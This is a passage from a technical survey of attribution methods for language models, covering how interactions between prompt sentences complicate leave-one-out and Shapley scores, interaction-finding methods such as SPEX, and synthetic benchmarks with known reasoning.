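The variable-tracking scores also differ greatly from those that Pan and colleagues reported for the same model and type of task, although the two papers' retrieval scores are nearly identical. On variable tracking, AttnLRP recovered 21.2% of the relevant tokens in Pan and colleagues' results and 83.4% in Liang and colleagues' results. Information flow routes recovered 13.6% and 81.2%. For this task, Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the body of the passage and explained only the answer tokens, which may account for much of the gap.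 Information flow routes lost most of its score between retrieval and variable tracking in Pan and colleagues' results, but its score rose by more than two thirds in Liang and colleagues' results. AttnLRP beats leave-one-out on variable tracking in both papers, so the ranking of those two methods is more stable than their scores.

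## Deciding what a correct attribution is when tokens act together

Suppose a prompt contains two facts and a question:

> Ana's locker number is 14. The pool code is Ana's locker number plus 3. What is the pool code?

A model needs both sentences to work out the answer, 17. Let $v(ab)$ be the probability the model assigns to 17 when the prompt includes both the first sentence, $a$, and the second, $b$. Let $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ be the probabilities when it includes one sentence but not the other, and $v(\text{none})$ the probability when it contains only the question. In the ideal case, $v(ab)$ is 1 and the other three are 0.

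A correct attribution should credit both sentences. It is less clear how much credit each should get, and whether the scores should also show that neither sentence was useful without the other.

### Four ways two sentences can combine

We can measure the effect of sentence $a$ by removing it from the full prompt, which is leave-one-out, or by adding it to a prompt that contains only the question:

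$$\text{effect of removing } a = v(ab) - v(b) \qquad \text{effect of adding } a \text{ alone} = v(a) - v(\text{none})$$

With two sentences, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects, and the interaction is the difference between them:

$$I = v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{none})$$

An interaction is positive when the sentences have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when their effects overlap.

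The pool code is an AND case because the answer requires both sentences. In an OR case, the prompt could state Ana's locker number in both $a$ and $b$ and always include the rule about the pool code, so that either copy is enough. In an additive case, $a$ and $b$ could be two weak hints that the code is 17, each raising the probability by 0.5 whether or not the other is present.

In the XOR (exclusive or) case, either sentence alone has an effect, but the two together cancel out. Suppose Ben's locker number is 20, and the prompt says that Ana and Ben swapped lockers on Monday ($a$) and swapped lockers on Tuesday ($b$). After one swap the pool code would be 23, but after two it is 17 again. The table uses the probability of 23 as the output for this case and the probability of 17 for the others.

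| Case | v(none) | v(a) | v(b) | v(ab) | Leave-one-out (a, b) | Shapley (a, b) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| XOR, both present | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2 |

The Shapley values are identical in the first three cases, so those scores alone can't show whether the model combined two facts, had the same fact twice, or added up two hints. Leave-one-out separates these cases, but it gives both copies of a repeated fact a score of 0, the same as an irrelevant sentence.

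In the XOR case, both sentences matter but have Shapley values of 0. An auditor would normally explain 17, the answer the model gave, rather than 23. Explaining 17 reverses the signs, so the leave-one-out scores are 1 and 1, as in the AND case, and the interaction is +2. The Shapley values are still 0.

Gradient methods follow the same pattern if we let $a$ and $b$ vary smoothly between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). AND becomes the product $ab$, and OR becomes $a + b - ab$. When both sentences are present, the gradient with respect to $a$ is 1 for AND and 0 for OR, which matches leave-one-out. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from both sentences absent to both present. It gives each sentence 0.5 in both cases, which matches the Shapley value. Language models are not this simple, but the example shows that a gradient method can miss repeated evidence for the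 same reason that leave-one-out does.

### Why a single planted message hides these differences

The haystack test already involves an AND between inputs, because a model can only give the password if the prompt contains both the secret message and the question that asks for it. But the Hit Ratio counts any division of credit between the two as correct.

If the tester instead treats the question as fixed and scores only the rest of the prompt, the message is the only relevant part left. Removing it lowers the probability of the password from 1 to 0, and adding it to a prompt with only the question raises the probability from 0 to 1. The message's leave-one-out score and Shapley value are therefore both 1, and it has no other relevant part to interact with. A method can then get full marks even if nobody has decided which of these quantities it should measure.

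If the same message were planted twice, leave-one-out would give each copy a score near 0, even though the model had clearly used at least one.

### Necessary, sufficient or jointly responsible

A sentence is necessary if removing it would change the answer. A set of sentences is sufficient if the model would give the same answer from that set alone. Sentences are jointly responsible if the answer depends on their combination. In the AND case, each sentence is necessary and only the pair is sufficient. In the OR case, neither sentence is necessary and each is sufficient on its own.

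The right definition of a correct attribution depends on what the attribution is for. Someone adding citations to an answer needs a sufficient set of sentences, while someone investigating a reasoning error needs to know which facts the model combined. For an auditor checking whether a decision depended on an applicant's gender, testing whether each sentence is necessary can mislead. If one sentence states the gender and another reveals it through a first name, removing either one may change nothing, and leave-one-out will then give both a score near 0. The auditor has to remove all the sentences that reveal the gender together.

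*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) builds this distinction into its answer keys. A minimal key is the smallest set of inputs that determines the output, and there may be several. A maximal key contains every input that carries relevant information. For the pool code, the two keys are the same. When the prompt states the locker number twice, there are two minimal keys, each with one copy, and the maximal key contains both.

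The answer key depends on the input values as well as the rule, so it has to be worked out for each prompt. If an AND gate outputs true, all its inputs were needed. If it outputs false, any one false input is enough to explain the result, so any other false inputs are redundant. The reverse holds for an OR gate, where one true input is enough to explain a true output, but a false output needs every input to be false.

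Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small neural networks on 21 datasets built from AND, OR and XOR gates, and added inputs that never affected the output. They then tested 14 attribution methods, including integrated gradients, a Shapley estimator and relevance propagation, mainly on networks that had learned their task perfectly. A method failed on an example if a needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Many methods did worse when the output depended on several inputs together than when the evidence was redundant. One likely reason is that a method has to score every needed input highly in the first case, but only one of the redundant inputs in the second.

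These were small image-style networks and two-layer transformers, so the failure rates may not apply to language models. But using irrelevant inputs as a baseline would be easy to copy. A tester could add "Ben's bicycle is red" to the pool prompt and require both needed sentences to rank above it.

Negative scores also need a rule. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried leaving them unchanged, setting them to zero and taking absolute values. Integrated gradients did best with absolute values, and the Shapley estimator they call KernelSHAP did best with negative scores set to zero. They chose the best treatment for each method using the same measure they later reported, so the results probably look slightly better than they should.

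Whether two sentences interact can depend on whether the output is measured in probabilities or log probabilities, both of which are in common use. Suppose the model gives 17 a probability of 0.01 from the question alone, 0.1 with either sentence added, and 1 with both. In probabilities, the interaction is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.01, or 0.81. In log probabilities, it is 0, because each sentence multiplies the probability by ten and so adds the same amount to its logarithm whether or not the other is present.

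The pool code therefore has no single correct attribution. Testers should decide before scoring any method whether they are asking about necessity, sufficiency or joint responsibility, and which output scale they will use. Otherwise they can choose the definition that suits the method they prefer.

### Finding interactions in long prompts

For a short prompt, a tester can measure the interactions between pairs of sentences directly. With 20 sentences, this takes 211 runs: one with the full prompt, 20 with one sentence removed, and 190 with a pair removed. Testing pairs can still miss evidence. If the prompt states Ana's locker number three times, removing any two copies leaves the third, so every single-sentence score and every pairwise interaction is 0. Testing larger sets soon takes too many runs, since 100 sentences contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

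Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid testing every set by assuming that only a few interactions are large. Their method works as follows:

1. Mask many different combinations of words or sentences, run the model on each, and record the output. For question answering, the output is the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer.
2. Describe the recorded outputs as a sum of effects, one for each set of parts. The effect of a set changes sign depending on whether an odd or even number of its members are present.
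3. Find the few sets with large effects. The masks follow an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy lines. A large effect leaves a recognisable pattern across the masked runs, and a decoder identifies the set that produced it.
4. Use this short list of effects as a simplified model, or surrogate, of how the language model responds to masking.

If $m_i$ is 1 when part $i$ is present and 0 when it is masked, the surrogate has the form

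$$\hat{f}(m) = \sum_{k \in K} (-1)^{\langle m, k \rangle} \hat{F}(k)$$

where $K$ is the short list of sets, $\langle m, k \rangle$ counts the members of $k$ that are present, and $\hat{F}(k)$ is the size of the effect. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off. With two parts, $F(ab)$ is exactly a quarter of the interaction $I$. In the AND case, the coefficients for $a$, $b$ and $ab$ all have size 0.25. In the XOR case, the single coefficients are 0 and only $F(ab)$ remains, at −0.5.

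Kang and colleagues judge a surrogate by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output across random masks that the surrogate predicts. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse. The best additive model of the locker example has an $R^2$ of 1 in the additive case, two thirds in the AND and OR cases, and 0 in the XOR case. A low $R^2$ means that additive scores have left something out, but it can't be used to tell whether the missing part is cooperation or redundancy.

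They compared methods on three datasets. The first is the multi-hop set HotpotQA, with its articles divided into sentences. DROP has questions that involve counting, sorting or adding up facts from a paragraph, divided into words. The third is a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. LIME fits an additive surrogate and SHAP estimates Shapley values. These are the average $R^2$ values for the shortest and longest inputs in each dataset:

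| Dataset and number of parts | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

On short multi-hop questions, the additive model misses most of the effect of removing sentences. A shortage of data can't explain this, because eleven sentences have only 2,048 possible combinations and the budget for inputs of that size was 16,128 masked runs. Surrogates that included pairs of sentences reached 0.63 on these questions, those with triples 0.77, and those with sets of four 0.84. Film reviews of the same length, where single words carry more of the meaning, are much closer to additive.

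SPEX's advantage over LIME on HotpotQA falls from 0.49 on the shortest prompts to 0.10 on the longest. SHAP does poorly, but Shapley values divide up the total effect and aren't designed to predict the output under random masks. The test also removes about half the prompt each time, so a high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that the same interactions occur when the model has the whole prompt.

With the same number of masked runs, SPEX's strongest interactions matched HotpotQA's human-labelled supporting sentences better than those from two other interaction methods. In one 128-sentence prompt, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three labelled sentences. Matching human labels makes the interactions plausible, but they may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

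#### A reasoning error in GPT-4o mini

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people, so that the trolley was heading away from the people. There was no reason to pull the lever, and pulling it might cause some physical strain. When asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, the model wrongly chose false 92.1% of the time.

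SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", which is hard to interpret because the word is harmless on its own. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Together these words are typical of the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it. The interaction is a more useful diagnosis than a list of single words. But they don't report changing those four words to see whether the error goes away, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

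They did run such a check on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, which made the same mistake. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, about the physical strain, and found a strong interaction among the words "you haven't yet". The sentence should have helped, because it gives a further reason not to pull the lever. Deleting it raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This supports SPEX's finding that the sentence was harmful, but it doesn't test the three-word interaction separately, and most of the errors remained.

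#### The cost, and a cheaper version

With the settings used for these results, SPEX needs between 16,128 and 43,008 masked runs to explain one output, depending on the number of parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They observed that large interactions usually contain smaller ones. If sentences $a$, $b$ and $c$ interact strongly, some of the pairs among them probably do too.

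ProxySPEX masks random parts of the prompt and fits gradient boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree splits first on the part that best predicts the output and then splits further within each branch, which suits interactions that build on smaller ones. The method then extracts the interactions from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in two of the datasets.

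Interactions are worth fitting only if there are enough masked runs to estimate them. Averaged over four datasets, including HotpotQA and DROP, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than an additive surrogate, but the original SPEX often did worse than the surrogate at the same budget. When Butler and colleagues used each method to choose which parts to remove, SPEX beat the surrogate only on film reviews, because it had too few masked runs on the other three datasets.

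The shortcut can also miss interactions that matter for reasoning. In the XOR case, neither sentence has an average effect alone, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve the tree's fit. Simulations by Butler and colleagues confirm that boosted trees do badly when large interactions have no smaller ones inside them. They directly measured how often the smaller interactions are present in film reviews and image captions, but not in multi-hop questions. A puzzle with two swaps that cancel out might not have these smaller interactions.

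### Second-order scores without pairs

The word "second-order" in the description of a method doesn't guarantee that it measures interactions between tokens. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the model's output, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* presents its use as a way to capture interaction effects that gradients miss. The method gives each token $i$ the score

$$\text{Attr}(x_i) = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma K_i)$$

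$M_i$ measures how much attention flows from the token to the predicted word, weighted by the size of the vectors it passes on. $S_i$ is the curvature of the log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $K_i$ is the change in the whole predicted distribution when only that token is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

The curvature term can help where the gradient is flat but a larger change would still affect the output. However, $S_i$ uses only the part of the Hessian that relates a token to itself, so it misses the interaction between $a$ and $b$. In the smooth version of the AND case, where the output is $ab$, the second derivatives with respect to $a$ alone and $b$ alone are both 0. HETA leaves out the mixed derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$, which is 1.

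The masking term credits both sentences in the AND case, but it masks one token at a time, so it misses repeated evidence, as leave-one-out does. The final scores are never negative and belong to single tokens, so they can't show whether two tokens worked together, duplicated each other or cancelled out.

HETA still did very well in its own paper's tests. On TellMeWhy, a set of questions about why characters in a story act as they do, it scored 9.2 with the model GPT-J, while the best of nine other methods scored 1.89. The score is based on how far the output shifts when the input is perturbed according to the attributions. Removing any of HETA's three components made the results worse, so the curvature term seems to be useful, even if it doesn't identify pairs.

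The results of the two-segment test described earlier are hard to interpret. The score is defined as one share of the total attribution minus another, so it can't be higher than 1, but the published values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10. The calculation must differ from the stated definition, so we can't tell much from the size of HETA's lead.

### Words that act through other words

Tokens also act together within a sentence. In the dance-class problem, "remaining" affects the answer only by changing which students the 25% refers to. In the pool prompt, "3" is useful only with "plus", which in turn needs a number to add. If the answer key lists only the numbers 14 and 3, a method would lose points for crediting "plus", even though that word specifies the operation.

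Some of these links are grammatical and others depend on meaning. Suppose the prompt also gives Ben's locker number. In the sentence about the pool code, "Ana's" modifies "locker number" and determines whose locker the code depends on. No grammatical link connects that phrase to the sentence that gives the number 14, so the model has to match them as references to the same locker. Scoring whole sentences hides the grammatical interactions and leaves the one between the two facts, which may be what an auditor wants. Scoring tokens includes both kinds of interaction, so the answer key has to cover both.

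Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured how interactions relate to grammar in two older models, BERT and GPT-2. BERT is a masked model, which predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. GPT-2 is autoregressive, like most current language models, and predicts each word from the text before it. They replaced two words in a passage with padding, first separately and then together, and calculated the same difference as $I$ above for the model's whole predicted distribution. They kept only the size of the result, not its sign, so the AND and OR cases would score the same.

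Syntactic distance here is the number of grammatical links between two words in a parse of the sentence. Among pairs the same number of words apart, those with a smaller syntactic distance tended to interact more, in every group where the correlation was statistically significant. This pattern was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2, especially for words far apart in the text. In GPT-2, closeness in the text mattered more, and neighbouring words interacted much more strongly than in BERT.

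Idioms such as "break a leg" are a useful check because their meaning can't be built from the separate words. In BERT, words in the same fixed expression interacted more than average at all distances. In GPT-2, they did so mainly when the words were further apart or further from the predicted word. This is some evidence that the interaction measure picks up combined meaning, although other features of fixed expressions could contribute to the result.

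In both models, interactions became much weaker as the pair got further from the word being predicted. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, in which each word contributes separately, regardless of order or structure. Additive scores would be good enough for distant evidence if this were generally true, but it may not extend to multi-hop questions. Those are designed to require combining distant facts, which predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article rarely does. The HotpotQA results, from a newer Llama model, suggest that interactions between sentences matter a great deal when the task requires them. BERT and GPT-2 are also too small and old to settle how current models handle a word like "remaining".

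### When additive scores are enough

Additive scores can be easier to compute and interpret. Leave-one-out needs 101 runs for 100 sentences, while SPEX would need more than 30,000 at the settings above. A single score per sentence is easy to show as a heat map, and Kang et al. and Butler et al. both acknowledge that interactions take more effort to interpret. For HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 127 sentences, the SPEX surrogate had 73 terms on average. An additive method would give about as many scores, but each SPEX term can refer to a set of sentences, and these sets can overlap.

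The ambiguity of Shapley values may not matter to someone who only wants to find the evidence. Shapley values give both sentences 0.5 whether the model combined them or could have used either, so both would rank near the top. This fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that additive scores were good enough to choose passages for multi-hop questions. Additive scores are not enough to tell whether a model combined two facts, or whether deleting one source would remove its influence.

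An auditor can also use additive scores to shortlist sentences and then test the interactions among them. Five sentences have only 32 subsets, so the auditor can run them all while keeping the rest of the prompt in place. The shortlist should come from more than one method, since leave-one-out misses repeated facts and Shapley values can miss effects that cancel out. Taking the top sentences from both methods would catch the repeated locker number and the two swaps.

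## Building tasks whose reasoning is known in advance

Suppose a model is given articles about two films and has to say which film's director was born first. A careful reader would need both birth dates. The model could instead recall the answer from training, or guess that one director is older because his or her film is silent. Any of these methods can produce the correct answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which sentences the model used.

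Researchers build tasks in which only certain parts of the input determine the answer. They then check that the model's output changes when those parts change, which gives them a known dependence to score attributions against. The check matters as much as the design, because a model may reach the answer in a way the designer didn't intend.

### Image classifiers trained to follow a rule

This approach has a precedent in computer vision. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) starts with a classifier that recognises baseball bats. The classifier might rely on the bat itself, or on the player and glove that usually appear with one. In the second case, a correct attribution would highlight the player and the glove but not the bat.

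Kim and colleagues' benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They trained a separate network for each of seven rules. Two rules are simple and depend on one object (for example, "answer 1 if the large box is present"). Of the five complex rules, one gives 1 only if both boxes are present, and the other four are conditional. In one conditional rule, the small box decides the answer if the large box is present, and otherwise the letter does.

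The objects can appear in 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues tested each network on new images of every combination that its rule covered, and accuracy was 90–100% each time. They could also confirm which objects changed the prediction by generating images that differed in a single object.

Kim and colleagues then ran ten saliency methods (the usual name for attribution methods in vision), some in several versions, and scored them in two ways. The first score, overlap, takes the highest-scored pixels and the pixels of the relevant objects, with the same number in each set, and divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. They set the threshold at 0.5, so a method has to find two thirds of the relevant pixels to reach it. The second score is the share of the total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, much like the Hit Ratio, and its threshold is also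 0.5.

The share can reveal errors that overlap misses. In one of their illustrations, every pixel of the relevant object scores 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object scores 0.8. Overlap is perfect because the relevant pixels rank highest, but the irrelevant object gets 24% of the attribution.

On the simple rules, most methods averaged above 0.5. The main exceptions were plain gradients and three related methods. On the complex rules, every method averaged below 0.5 on overlap, though integrated gradients, relevance propagation and the related method DeepLIFT narrowly reached 0.5 on attribution share. The two boxes cover only 116 of the 4,096 pixels, so even methods well below 0.5 did much better than random scores would.

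The averages also hid failures on particular images. When Kim and colleagues looked at combinations with both relevant and irrelevant objects, one version of DeepLIFT met the threshold on every combination for both simple rules. On the complex rules, only one version of relevance propagation did so, and only for the rule that requires both boxes.

One of the hardest cases came from a rule in which the small box matters only if the large box is present. For images with the large box and the letter B but no small box, the answer key marks only the large box as relevant. Of the 15 versions of the methods, 13 had their lowest attribution share on this combination, and most attributed more to the irrelevant letter. Attributing the answer to the letter was an error, but the answer key is also incomplete, because the network's answer depends on the small box being absent too. A heat map can't show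 that part of the rule because an absent object has no pixels to highlight.

Kim and colleagues found the same drop from simple to complex rules with two larger network designs. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score fell far below 0.5, even on the simple rules.

These figures don't carry over to language models. Kim and colleagues trained each network from scratch on one rule, whereas a language model has already learned other patterns in earlier training. SMERF's objects are also separate shapes, while a word such as "remaining" changes what other words refer to. Even the ranking of methods may not hold. In SMERF, plain gradients were among the weakest methods and integrated gradients among the strongest, but Ye and colleagues found roughly the reverse on language models.

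### Prompts that fit two rules

Ye and colleagues use in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from worked examples in its prompt. Almost all the examples fit two rules, and one disambiguating example shows which rule is correct. They borrowed this design from cognitive science, where researchers use ambiguous examples to find out which rules learners prefer. Besides the task with "add two letters" and "double the letters", there are four others:

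| Task | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Position or odd letter | Copy the letter in a fixed position | Copy the letter that differs from the rest |
| Multiply or add | Multiply the number of letters | Add a fixed number of letters |
| Verb or object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city |
| Tense or article | True if the verb ends in "-ing" | True if the first word is "The" |
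| Adjective or title case | True if there is an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case |

In the verb-or-object task, the ambiguous examples are sentences that pair "like" with a city, labeled True, or "love" with an animal, labeled False. The disambiguating example pairs "like" with an animal. If it is labeled True, the verb determines the label, and if it is labeled False, the object does. The model must then label a sentence that pairs "love" with a city.

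The sixth task, associative recall, is the small lookup task described earlier and serves as a retrieval control. Its prompts have nearly the same format as the reasoning prompts, and the model, unit of attribution and score are the same. A difference in results between recall and reasoning is therefore better evidence about reasoning than a comparison between separate studies.

Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters: three sizes of Gemma-2, two of Llama-2, and Mistral-7B. Each task has 200 or 360 questions, depending on the version of the paper. Each rule is correct on half of the questions, and the position of the disambiguating example varies at random. Prompts have 10, 50 or 100 examples.

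A test like this means little if the model ignores the disambiguating example, so Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task with 1,200 practice prompts whose words didn't appear in the test. Afterwards, every model except Gemma-2-9B answered at least 97% of the 10-example prompts correctly. Gemma-2-9B scored 85.5% on the position task and 94.8% on the verb task. Attribution scores count only the questions the model answered correctly.

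Fine-tuning can make the tasks closer to retrieval than intended. After training on hundreds of prompts with the same two rules, a model no longer has to work out what the rules might be, and can instead find the one unusual example and check its label. However, Ye and colleagues also ran the attribution methods on the original models. Accuracy was fairly low on the three tasks with sentences, but the overall pattern across tasks and models was similar.

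For leave-one-out, Ye and colleagues removed a whole example instead of adding up token scores. Most of the methods explain why the model gave the correct answer rather than the one the other rule would produce. This contrast suits the task well because only the disambiguating example favours one answer over the other. The exception is integrated gradients, which they ran without the contrast. Some of its poor performance may be because it was used to answer a less specific question.

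### Results on recall and reasoning

Leave-one-out was generally the best method, and gradient norm usually beat the more elaborate gradient methods. Input times gradient also depends on the size of each token's embedding, which largely reflects general properties such as word frequency. Ye and colleagues suggest that this doesn't help when the prompt consists of single letters, numbers and random words.

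No method was reliable on all the tasks. The three tasks with sentences were hard for every method, and some methods did badly even on recall. So when a method fails on a reasoning task, the reasoning isn't always the cause, and the recall control helps show whether it is.

Recall also has a weakness as a test, because an attribution method could pass it by matching text, without tracking anything the model did. One baseline ignores the model and picks the example whose text is most similar to the question plus its answer, measured by edit distance (the number of characters that would have to change). In the recall task, the right example is identical to the question plus its answer, so the distance is zero and the baseline is correct by construction. The same baseline did poorly on the tasks as a whole.

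In the recall prompt that Ye and colleagues print, the correct answer is 6, the number paired with "they", but two other words in the list are also paired with 6. Those two examples might slightly raise the probability of the answer, much as a repeated fact would, yet only the example with "they" is credited in the answer key.

Gradient methods tended to get worse as the Gemma-2 models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, while prompting the model to name the most helpful example worked better with larger models. But Ye and colleagues put the correct answer in that prompt, so the model only had to work out which example would justify it. A capable model can do this without identifying what influenced its own earlier answer. Scores based on the answer key can't distinguish finding a justification from identifying an influence, because any method gets credit for naming the logically decisive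 example.

On some tasks, every method except input times gradient was also biased towards examples near the start or the end of the prompt. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines similar biases, towards certain positions and towards particular words and punctuation marks, in six attribution methods applied to BERT-based text classifiers.

### Default rules

With Gemma-2-2B, leave-one-out put the disambiguating example first only about 50 to 56% of the time on four of the five reasoning tasks. As the position task showed earlier, a model may have a default rule that makes this example unnecessary. Ye and colleagues checked for this in every task by removing the example and recording how often the model still answered correctly:

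| Task | Still correct when rule A applies | Still correct when rule B applies |
|---|---|---|
| Position or odd letter | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| Multiply or add | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Verb or object | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Tense or article | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% |

On three tasks, the model had a default rule that it followed almost every time. In the verb-or-object task, it always followed the verb rule. Removing the disambiguating example therefore changes the answer only when the object rule is correct. Leave-one-out gives the example a high score in that case, and a score near zero when the verb rule is correct.

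A rough calculation shows that this is enough to explain the results. The default rule is correct on half the prompts. On those, the disambiguating example is no more likely to rank first than any of the other nine, so it comes first about 10% of the time. On the other half it should always come first. The expected accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 55\%$$

which is close to what Ye and colleagues found.

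The results on the other two tasks are harder to explain. In both, the model chose one rule about two thirds of the time after the removal, so the default seems about equally strong. Yet leave-one-out scored 51.1% on adjective or title case and 92.2% on multiply or add.

One possible reason is that leave-one-out measures probabilities, while the table counts only final answers. Suppose that without the disambiguating example, the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 on every prompt. Removing the example then lowers the probability of the correct answer from nearly 1 to about a half, so the example ranks first even where the final answer stays the same. If the model without the example is instead confident on every prompt, but its choice of rule depends on the particular words, removing the example has no effect on about half the prompts, and leave-one-out should again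 score about 55%.

Both cases can produce the same percentages in the table because each rule is correct half the time, so accuracy after the removal has to average about 50% whatever the default is. To detect this problem, testers should record the probability of each answer as well as the answer itself. The multiply-or-add result would make sense if the model was usually unsure on that task, but the published accuracies aren't enough to confirm this.

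### Whether the method or the answer key is wrong

In the position-or-odd-letter task, the disambiguating example shows the letters k i k k and gives either k, the letter in third place, or i, the odd one out. The rest of the prompt fits both rules. Gemma-2-2B answered 99% of these prompts correctly, which it could do only by following the disambiguating example under both rules. So changing that example's answer from k to i would almost always change the model's answer, although deleting the example when the position rule is correct almost never does.

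The answer therefore depends on what the example says, even on prompts where removing the example wouldn't change the answer. This resembles the prompt that stated Ana's locker number twice, where leave-one-out gave both copies a score near zero. Here the model's default rule acts as the second copy, but it isn't in the prompt, so no input attribution method can assign it a score.

Leave-one-out correctly shows whether the model would have answered differently without the example, and by that standard the answer key is wrong for about half the prompts. But the answer key is right about whether changing what the example shows would have changed the answer, which leave-one-out misses. An auditor checking for gender bias usually wants to know whether the model would have answered differently for another gender. Changing the stated gender tests this better than deleting it, because a model may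 assume a gender when the prompt gives none.

Because of the default rule, a method that perfectly measured the effect of removal would score only about 55% on the three tasks with a strong default. A gradient method that scored higher wouldn't necessarily be more faithful, since it might be reacting to the one example with an unusual pattern.

Replacing the disambiguating example is a fairer way to check that the answer depends on it than removing it, because leave-one-out, one of the methods under test, also works by removal. Keeping only the prompts where removal changes the answer would give a cleaner answer key, but it would also select exactly the prompts on which leave-one-out succeeds.

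### Comparison with the haystack results

The results for gradient methods seem to conflict with those from the haystack test. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient norm was one of the weakest methods and that its Hit Ratio collapsed as prompts grew. In Ye and colleagues' experiments it was usually the best gradient method. On Gemma-2-2B, the gradient methods also kept their accuracy or improved as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, although the chance of guessing the right example fell from 10% to 1%. (Ye and colleagues left integrated gradients out of this comparison because of the computing cost.) The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

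| | Zhang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tokens, added up by region | Whole examples |
| Score | Share of attribution on relevant text | How often the key example ranks first |
| Rest of the prompt | Unrelated essay | Examples in the same format |
| Output explained | Probability of the password | Mostly the gap between two candidate answers |
| Longest prompts | 10,000 tokens | 100 examples |
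| Models | 7 to 14 billion parameters, no extra training | 2 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned for each task |

#### Prompt length

Much of the disagreement about length arises because the Hit Ratio automatically falls as irrelevant text is added. Checking whether the key example ranks first avoids this problem, because it compares that example's score with each of the others separately, not with their total. Once we correct for the Hit Ratio's automatic decline, gradient norm on Mistral-7B performs poorly at 1,000 tokens and no worse at 10,000.

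The studies also use prompts of different lengths. An example in the recall task has roughly eight tokens, so 100 examples come to about 800 tokens, which is shorter than any prompt in the main haystack comparison. The finding that gradient methods work with many examples is therefore no evidence of how they perform on prompts of 10,000 tokens.

Adding ambiguous examples may make the task easier for a method, because the disambiguating example is more unusual among 99 of them than among nine. Adding text to a haystack prompt doesn't have this effect once the password sentence already stands out.

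#### Ranking of methods

A simple reason why gradient norm did poorly in one study and well in the other is that it was compared with different methods. The Hit Ratio's dependence on length can't explain the difference, since every method was given the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues' comparison included AT2, AtMan, TokenSHAP and their own method, none of which Ye and colleagues tested. Only gradient norm and input times gradient were in both comparisons. On single-token passwords, input times gradient had the higher Hit Ratio in eight of twelve combinations of model and length, often by a small margin, while Ye and colleagues usually found gradient norm ahead. The studies therefore conflict directly only on this pair of methods, which scored similarly on retrieval.

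The retrieval and reasoning results also partly agree on two methods that intervene on the model's attention, AtMan and Ye and colleagues' version of leave-one-out. AtMan beat both gradient methods in all twelve haystack settings, and leave-one-out usually beat them on the two-rule tasks. This suggests that methods that intervene on the model may keep their advantage over simple gradients when the task requires reasoning, at least where one part of the prompt is decisive.

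The choice of unit probably helped gradient norm as well. On haystack prompts, misplaced credit often went to punctuation and common words. Every example in Ye and colleagues' prompts has the same commas and labels, so this noise adds a similar amount to each example's score and has little effect on the ranking. The overall trends were the same when they used each example's highest-scoring token instead of the sum, so example length doesn't seem to explain the results.

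A bias towards the ends of the prompt raises a method's Hit Ratio but lowers its accuracy in Ye and colleagues' test, where the disambiguating example can be anywhere.

None of these differences separates retrieval from reasoning. The recall control does, but only the low rank of integrated gradients clearly transferred between the two.

### Adding written reasoning

In these experiments the model answers immediately after the examples. In one test in their appendix, Ye and colleagues instead asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B to work through the multiply-or-add task step by step in writing before answering. One prompt contains the pair "which, 1" → "which, 3" among nine others that turn 2 into 4, then asks about "I, 3". The answer is 5 if the rule is to add two and 6 if it is to double.

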